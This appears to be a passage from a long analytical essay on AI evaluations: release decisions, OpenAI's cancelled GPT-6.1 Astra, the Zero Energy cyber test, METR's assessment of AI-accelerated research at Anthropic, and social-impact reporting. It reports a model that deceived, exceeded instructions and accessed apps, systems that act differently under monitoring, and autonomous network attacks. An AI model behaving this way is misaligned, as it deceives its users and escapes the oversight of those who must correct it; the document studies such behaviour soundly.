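Leicht worries most about what happens when companies publish alarming results and release the models anyway. Either the results show a serious present danger, in which case evaluators should call for the release to stop, or they show only where the technology is heading, in which case the alarm about the current model is exaggerated. Each time nothing bad follows, the next warning becomes easier to ignore, because opponents of regulation can say that evaluators were worried about the last model too. Leicht would like evaluations to lead to a definite recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this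 with no limitations", and a statement of whether the concern is about this model or future ones.

The two accounts can be reconciled. A frightening capability score can help advertise a model without jeopardizing its launch, as long as no rule ties the release to the score. Neither account gives reason to expect a developer to cancel a launch because of how its model behaved.

### A cancelled launch and a withdrawn promise

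In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal had revealed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for further directions.

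When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that observers had expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

The decision is good evidence that safety tests can interfere with a launch. Stein-Perlman had not expected test results to affect companies' release decisions much. The decision also doesn't fit Leicht's pattern, because the worrying result concerned the model's propensities and it had a consequence. OpenAI seems not to have sought publicity for the decision, since a newspaper reported it first.

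But OpenAI probably lost less than usual by holding this model back. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it had a new model to sell in the meantime, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In the earlier example of a release decision, delay meant losing 5 units and was the better choice if the chance of danger was above 5%. If a replacement is nearly ready and delay loses only 1 unit, that threshold falls to 1%, so even a fairly weak warning can change the decision.

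Commercial interest may have favoured the same decision as safety. Few customers want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have hesitated to sell this model even without a safety framework. A harder case would be a danger that customers don't notice, such as a model that serves them well but also helps strangers attack a hospital. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" also leaves unclear how high the bar was.

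The decision also does little to weaken the case against outside evaluation, because OpenAI based its choice on internal testing and could have decided otherwise.

A company can change its framework as well as its decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The usual argument against such commitments is that a company that stops alone falls behind rivals that continue, so the danger remains and a relatively cautious company has less influence over it. This argument has some force, but it depends on what rivals would do, which a company can't learn by testing its own model. The usual argument for the commitments is that if every company waits for the others, no test result will make any of them stop.

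Dropping a promise to pause makes a test less useful if a pause was the only response a bad result would have triggered. But a company can still respond in other ways. Two months after the change, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what the model could do. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in 2026 shows that a company may also stop some work without waiting for its rivals, though such a short halt is little evidence of whether it would accept a long delay.

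### From puzzles to a defended network

Hacking tests have changed a great deal since Cybench. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the player knows that the author has planted a flaw, whereas a real intruder doesn't know whether there is a way in. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier simulated networks were more realistic than puzzles, but they still contained planted weaknesses. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of them, which simulated a small, weakly defended company.

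The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, reviewed the design.

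| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

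"Supported" is about right. Zero Energy is close to one of OpenAI's two descriptions of Critical, an attack on a well-protected target with no human help. The other description requires success against many real critical systems, and this was one simulated system. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network, but much weaker evidence that it would succeed on a different one. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

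The test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. With the safeguards off, the test measures what the model can do, which is what the Critical threshold concerns, but not how likely an attacker is to succeed with the public version.

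One proposed standard for safety evaluations has four criteria. Evaluators should be able to measure the result rigorously, the test should stay informative as models improve by large amounts, it should cover an ability that people clearly worry about, and the result should lead to a useful response. Zero Energy does well on the first criterion because a model either takes over the network or does not, and on the third because hacking is a widespread concern. The result is easy to score, but the test was slow and difficult to build. The extra effort went into making the question realistic.

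The test has been less good at staying informative, because it was saturated as soon as the institute used it, with success rates going from zero for one model to 100% for the next two. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Time and cost still distinguish the models. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost well under half as much. Evaluators can learn more from an expensive test if they record time and cost as well as success or failure.

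The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it about a week later with a Critical rating, and the institute published its results on 1 December. The test may have been of little use to OpenAI in deciding that rating. OpenAI had already rated the previous Astra model Critical in September, and it would probably have kept the rating even if the new model had failed on Zero Energy, because failure on one network would not have ruled out success on others. The test was more useful to people who run company networks. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience at once, and a chief executive who had assumed that good security practice would stop an AI attacker now has a reason to spend more on security.

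The four criteria can also conflict. Their proposer warns that attempts to predict a model's effects on the economy or on science from laboratory tests will often fail, because those effects depend too much on the surrounding world. This is sensible advice about what laboratory tests can show, but evaluators who used it to choose questions would trade relevance for rigor, avoiding some of the questions policymakers most need answered.

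### Who decides what outsiders can test

An outside evaluator can ask only the questions that a company's terms of access allow. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in the summer of 2026 that some testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

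Limits like these may favour easy questions even if nobody intends it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, twelve attempts on Zero Energy would take nearly eight days if the institute ran them one after another. The institute finished within four days, so it must have run several at once. A tester with a few days and a strict usage limit could not do this, but could easily finish a set of short questions with stored answers. Twelve runs at the median price cost only about $2,000, so model usage was not the main expense.

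Harder tests can be expensive to build for other reasons. Somebody asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to make a more difficult version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws alone would cost $2 million to $4 million for a set the size of Cybench, which has 40 puzzles.

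Companies also set the terms of evaluators' confidentiality agreements, which can affect what the public learns. The critic of outside evaluation reports that insiders said they could not criticise AI companies publicly without losing access. The claim is anonymous and second-hand, though it fits Chan's account. An evaluator who fears losing access may still run a difficult test, but has a reason to describe the result mildly or leave out a recommendation. This could help explain why evaluators so rarely make the definite recommendations Leicht wants. Evaluators would have less reason to hold back if the agreement let a company correct factual errors and remove dangerous details, but not block a conclusion.

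Leicht points out that some donors fund both evaluation groups and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can then say that the policy groups are finding work for their sister organisations, whether or not the tests are any good. Leicht suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses, and that government institutes or civil society groups hire them and choose what they test. This seems better than having developers hire them, since an evaluator paid by a developer would be in much the same position as the auditors Porter describes, who found it awkward to announce that a client was near bankruptcy. The arrangement would work only if the government institute or civil society group could get access to the models.

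Even generous access just before a release may come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of harm during testing. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day OpenAI confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any major training run of a certain kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers research and internal use as well as public release.

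OpenAI describes full safety cases of this sort as something to work towards, and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases would also change which questions are useful. A company deciding whether to continue a training run needs to know, during the run, whether the partly trained model could escape its test environment. An outside evaluator who first sees the finished model a few days before launch cannot help with that decision.

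## AI that speeds up AI research: from coding tests to company records

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If this help makes models improve much faster, a company may need stronger safeguards sooner than it planned, and a government may have less time to write rules. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for accelerated progress, which Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company meets it when it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.)

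At that point Anthropic plans to record its critical development work and to have AI systems look for suspicious behaviour by staff and by other AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic alignment tests. To decide when to start, the company has to know how fast its models are improving and how much of the change comes from AI. Most public measures cover something easier to score, such as whether a model can fix a bug.

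### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. In each task, the model reads a report of a real problem and changes the project's code to fix it, and automated tests then check the result. Scoring is quick and leaves no room for graders to disagree. But a project's maintainers also care whether new code is readable and fits the rest of the code.

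In METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for their inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

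Some of the rejected changes were just untidy, while others broke something else or did not fix the problem. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code, so METR does not claim that models can't meet the maintainers' standard. The study includes no models from 2026.

OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also reject a fix that works, because developers often write them to check one particular fix. METR looked for this problem in 27 cases and found it in one.

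If maintainers always rejected half of the changes that pass the automatic tests, the benchmark would overstate what models can do but would still show when progress sped up. It would mislead about the pace only if the gap between the automatic score and maintainers' acceptance rate were growing. METR found that the acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR counted only the leading models.

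### Time horizons

A benchmark score gives the share of tasks a model completes but not how much work those tasks involve. METR's time horizon accounts for that work by measuring how long the tasks take skilled people. METR gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker put it at about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 15 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview.

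The horizons of successive models had followed a surprisingly straight line on a logarithmic chart, meaning they had grown at a steady exponential rate. An acceleration would make the line steeper, so this measure addresses Anthropic's question more directly than a single benchmark score does.

METR's time-horizon measure becomes less precise as models improve, because METR needs tasks that the models often fail. By late 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose a model with a horizon of h hours succeeds on a task of t hours with probability 1 / (1 + t/h), and the longest tasks available take people 16 hours. A model with a 100-hour horizon would succeed on 86% of those tasks, and one with a 200-hour horizon on 93%. With ten such tasks, the expected difference is less than one success, so METR could hardly tell whether the horizon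 had doubled. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

A long horizon on self-contained tasks also doesn't show how much faster people work with AI. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, even though the best models at the time could already solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

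METR later had trouble with that kind of experiment as well. Developers in a new round had to do some of their tasks without AI, and METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50% of the developers were withholding tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore lost some of the tasks on which AI probably helps most, and METR thinks its new estimate of the benefit is likely too low.

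### From more code to better models

Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for general trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

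Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

The engineers knew that the company was counting pull requests, so the gain could be an example of Goodhart's law. They do not seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the changes became larger. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes later reversed stayed flat. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment, neither of which the company's target measured.

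The loss of human review may be acceptable for a software company, but it is more worrying for an AI developer that might lose track of what its own systems are doing. It is also fairly easy to measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. The difference in review between changes with and without traceable AI use disappeared after adjustment for who contributed them, so the clearest decline was among the heaviest users of automation.

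Accepted code is not a finished product, and He and colleagues caution that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity. Someone also has to decide what to build and check that it works, and faster coding speeds up these steps less.

An AI company's finished product is a more capable model. Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that, if each line of code is worth as much as before, such an increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

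The answer depends heavily on how much code matters to research. In one simple economic model, research output is

code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the weight of code. If a is 1/2 and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by √8, or about 2.8 times. If a is 1/4, output rises only 1.7 times. And if half of the new code is padding, so that the true increase is fourfold, the two answers fall to 2 and 1.4. The code count can be perfectly accurate and still leave open whether research has doubled.

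Outsiders can make similar counts only for code a company publishes. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 accepted changes to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. Anyone can repeat this analysis, but Codex is a product, and the code OpenAI uses to train its models is private.

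Even a count of the private code would not measure research judgement. Researchers who code faster can also waste more computing power on experiments that teach them nothing. Finding out whether the extra code leads to better models requires comparing how fast successive models improve, including unreleased ones, and only the company has the full records.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got access to such records in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the closest outside attempt so far to answer the question in Anthropic's policy. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data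 on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free in the analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025. Its estimates of the new pace, as a multiple of the old one, depend a great deal on the method:

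| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be a surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about as well as the main ones. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

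Private data made a clear difference to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain their scores by a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the usual rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

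Even with private access, METR's assessment has the weaknesses of benchmarks. Its conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and many of the benchmarks in the index are close to saturation. METR considers the link between these results and wider real-world ability uncertain.

Anthropic's threshold also requires AI to be a substantial cause of the acceleration, which no benchmark can establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus.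 Employees described early signs that AI could soon make important contributions to model training on its own, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

### Twelve times faster or twice as fast

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) agreed with that report's conclusion, but on other evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had suggested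 that a third party should ideally conduct such surveys and interviews.

The two figures may be compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons from the inputs to a better model. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find methods that use it more efficiently. Suppose that computing power contributes c to the yearly rate of progress and better methods contribute e. If c stays the same while the total doubles, the contribution from better methods has to become

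2 × (c + e) − c = 2e + c

This is three times its old value if c and e were equal, and 2.5 times if e was twice as large as c.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, a threefold gain requires nine times (3²) as much labour. Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Cotra therefore guesses that AI would now have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten, which is close to what the staff reported.

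The match depends heavily on the assumption that labour counts for half of the work of finding better methods. If it counted for two-thirds, a threefold gain would require only about five times as much labour, and if it counted for one-third, 27 times as much. The calculation therefore shows that a twelvefold gain for researchers could accompany a doubled pace, but it cannot confirm either number.

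### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to describe the kinds of material it could not discuss, which included estimates of how fast training methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

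Anyone can rerun SWE-bench and dispute the result, but to accept METR's answer, readers have to trust its judgement more than METR itself thinks ideal. METR's evidence was more relevant because it came from unreleased models and the people who built them, which is also why Anthropic withheld much of it.

METR disclosed several other facts that are relevant to this trust. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

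Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, but it justifies withholding the evidence from rival companies more than from governments. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the evidence. If officials could keep it confidential, they could check METR's reasoning without showing competitors how to speed up their research, though the public would still have to trust those who had seen it.

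### A threshold met by expectation

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

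A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, while METR's later estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. Nobody could measure the pace well enough to say which side of the threshold it was on, but a reader of the public report could easily have thought that Anthropic was some distance below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

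Anthropic changed its position in the documents for its stock market listing. On 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

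Companies have good reason to act on expectations of faster progress. Benchmark scores reflect a speed-up only after researchers have done the work and built the models, so a company that waits to observe a doubling will introduce its safeguards late. Anthropic admitted in the same filings that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

It is less clear what the measurements changed. METR's assessment came out five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but Anthropic had already warned that it might soon do so, and might have made the same announcement anyway. Anthropic also said it was still evaluating the implications. Zinner notes that Anthropic's policy separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

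Outsiders also cannot score the expectation behind the announcement, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It could publish a forecast that its index will rise at, say, two and a half times the old pace over the next year, and let METR check the result. Competitors would learn something about how fast Anthropic expects to move, but not how it plans to do it.

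## Social effects and use after release

An AI model can treat some groups of people worse than others, use a lot of electricity, or leave its users less able to make their own decisions. Effects like these are often hard to measure, and several are politically sensitive, so evaluators might neglect them for either reason. Questions that developers used to answer can help distinguish the two. If developers stop answering a question when it becomes controversial, difficulty is probably not the main cause, because controversy doesn't make a question harder to measure.

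### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, financial costs, privacy, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On most topics, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret properly.

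Buyers commonly rely on such reports instead of running their own tests. A company choosing a model to screen job applications, for example, would want to know whether it works equally well for all applicants.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap arises because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies topic by topic. A study of bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias, whereas a developer's report could score 0 on every topic. The developers' average is still low, since it means a typical topic got less than a vague mention.

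Working conditions had the least coverage. Only 8% of developers' reports covered them, and outsiders rarely covered them either. The next table shows how the detail in release reports changed, combining Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages weighted by the number of models.

| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content | 1.1 | 0.8 |
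| Bias | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mix of companies explains some of the decline. Among the developers that Reuel and colleagues compared, Meta averaged 2.75 on environmental costs while Anthropic and Mistral averaged 0, so the overall average depends on which companies are releasing models. But individual developers also began reporting less. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline is less certain for bias than for environmental costs, because the average for bias recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter.

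### What staff said about their incentives

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, at a commercial developer, said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad. A third thought the obstacle was that bias depends too much on context for good tests to exist.

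The best evidence that developers avoid some questions is their reporting on environmental impact, which declined between 2022 and 2025. Calculating emissions is not simple, because they depend on a data centre's location, which some computing providers won't disclose, but this difficulty does not explain the decline. Commercial secrecy might explain some of it, since a rival could use an electricity figure to estimate how much computing power went into a model.

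Reuel and colleagues attribute the missing information about working conditions partly to a lack of reliable methods. That seems right for psychological harm to moderators, but a developer can ask its contractors how many people they employ, in which countries and at what hourly pay. Outsiders can't find this out without the developer's help.

Developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic, even though it includes controversial subjects such as hate speech. Interviewees said that it was easier to define than the other topics and that companies feared damage to their reputation. Testing for hate speech may prevent an embarrassing reply, whereas publishing emissions figures may itself embarrass the company. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or are legally required.

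Ten interviews cannot show how common these motives are. The scores also cover only what developers published, so a score of 0 may mean that a company ran a test but did not publish it.

### Why practitioners left bias tests unused

People who test products for bias inside companies describe more trouble with the tests themselves. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners between June and August 2024. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to recognise that it exists. Researchers have published many datasets and tools for measuring such harms, but no more than two of the interviewees used any given one.

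All 12 interviewees had rejected public tests because the tests did not fit their products. One needed to test workplace situations, which differ from ordinary chat. Another found that many examples in a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable with public datasets because a model might have trained on them. Even a sound test could produce a number that nobody knew how to use, and one interviewee asked when a score would "become problematic".

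Other tests might have been useful, but practitioners had no time to find them, or could not use them because their employers' rules on licensing and customer data prevented it. One employer wanted a short list of cases that must never fail, which is hard to extract from a large benchmark. Four interviewees said they had little incentive to measure representational harms at all.

Several testers gave low priority to harms they did not know how to fix. This can be sensible, but test results they can't act on could still be valuable to a manager, who may be able to delay the launch or keep the product out of recruitment.

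The interviewees had similar trouble testing for disinformation and for whether a text is legal, but not for things they could observe directly, such as whether a system produces phone numbers. This suggests that difficulty is a real obstacle, not just an excuse. However, Harvey and colleagues spoke only to people whose job was to measure these harms, so they would not have heard from a company that had decided not to measure them. The researchers interviewed only one of the 73 likely candidates they emailed without an introduction, and they warn that people with complaints were probably more willing to talk.

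### Changes in official scope

Governments also decide which questions their own evaluators should ask. On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but quoted Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that the institute's work would not change.

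Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the staff were scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be", and did not decide what counts as bias. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body and that other parts of the department were dealing with bias. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) described security risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

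Critics saw the change as a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interprets the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national-security uses of AI. eWeek pointed out that the UK institute's stated goal at its launch in 2023 was to explore all the risks, including social harms. The word "always" is therefore hard to defend as a description of the official remit, though it may describe what the staff actually worked on.

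Kyle's reason is more about who should decide than about how hard the measurement is. How much unequal treatment a society should accept is a political question. But scientists can measure whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another and leave that judgement to ministers, just as they measure hacking ability and leave the response to others.

The UK AI Security Institute also kept some politically sensitive work. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, including the effects of widespread AI use on society and the use of AI to manipulate or persuade people. The institute later published large experiments on political persuasion in the journal *Science*. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that models became more persuasive as they grew, and that what made them more persuasive also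 tended to make them less accurate.

In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center's new remit emphasized risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, along with opposition to burdensome foreign rules. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House called on the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Before the renaming, Wired had reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness. One researcher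 who worked with the institute feared that discriminatory systems would go unchecked.

A request to delete named topics is much stronger evidence of a political choice than a failure to mention them. A guidance document can mention climate effects without a way to measure them. The administration's stated aim was to keep ideology out of AI, which is itself a political reason.

OpenAI gave a more technical reason when it removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. Under its revised framework, it tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Fortune that the decision ignored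 context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states.

OpenAI had published persuasion scores for earlier models, so measurement was probably not the main obstacle. Persuasion fits the last condition less well, because opinions usually change gradually. That condition is reasonable for choosing which dangers should stop a launch, but it leaves out even large harms if they build up slowly.

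The British government and OpenAI both said that they were moving a topic elsewhere. They may have wanted a sensible division of labour or to avoid awkward results, and readers cannot tell which from their statements. What happens to the topic afterwards is better evidence. Kyle's explanation would be much more convincing if another part of the British government regularly tested leading models for bias. The programme he named, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports the development of solutions to bias, which is different from testing leading models for it.

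### Watching systems after release

Some effects appear only when people use a system in ordinary life. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the renamed US center, reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025. The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six categories:

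| Category | Main question | A difficulty they found |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers for comparison are often late, costly or missing |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Records are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Monitors know little about who the users are or what they want |
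| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Rules vary between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Incident reports may miss a harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Evaluators mostly test models before release in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. One workshop participant noted that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. After release, the people who could study real use often lack the information to do so. A developer may not know what its customers have built with a model, and the customers may be unwilling or legally unable to share their records.

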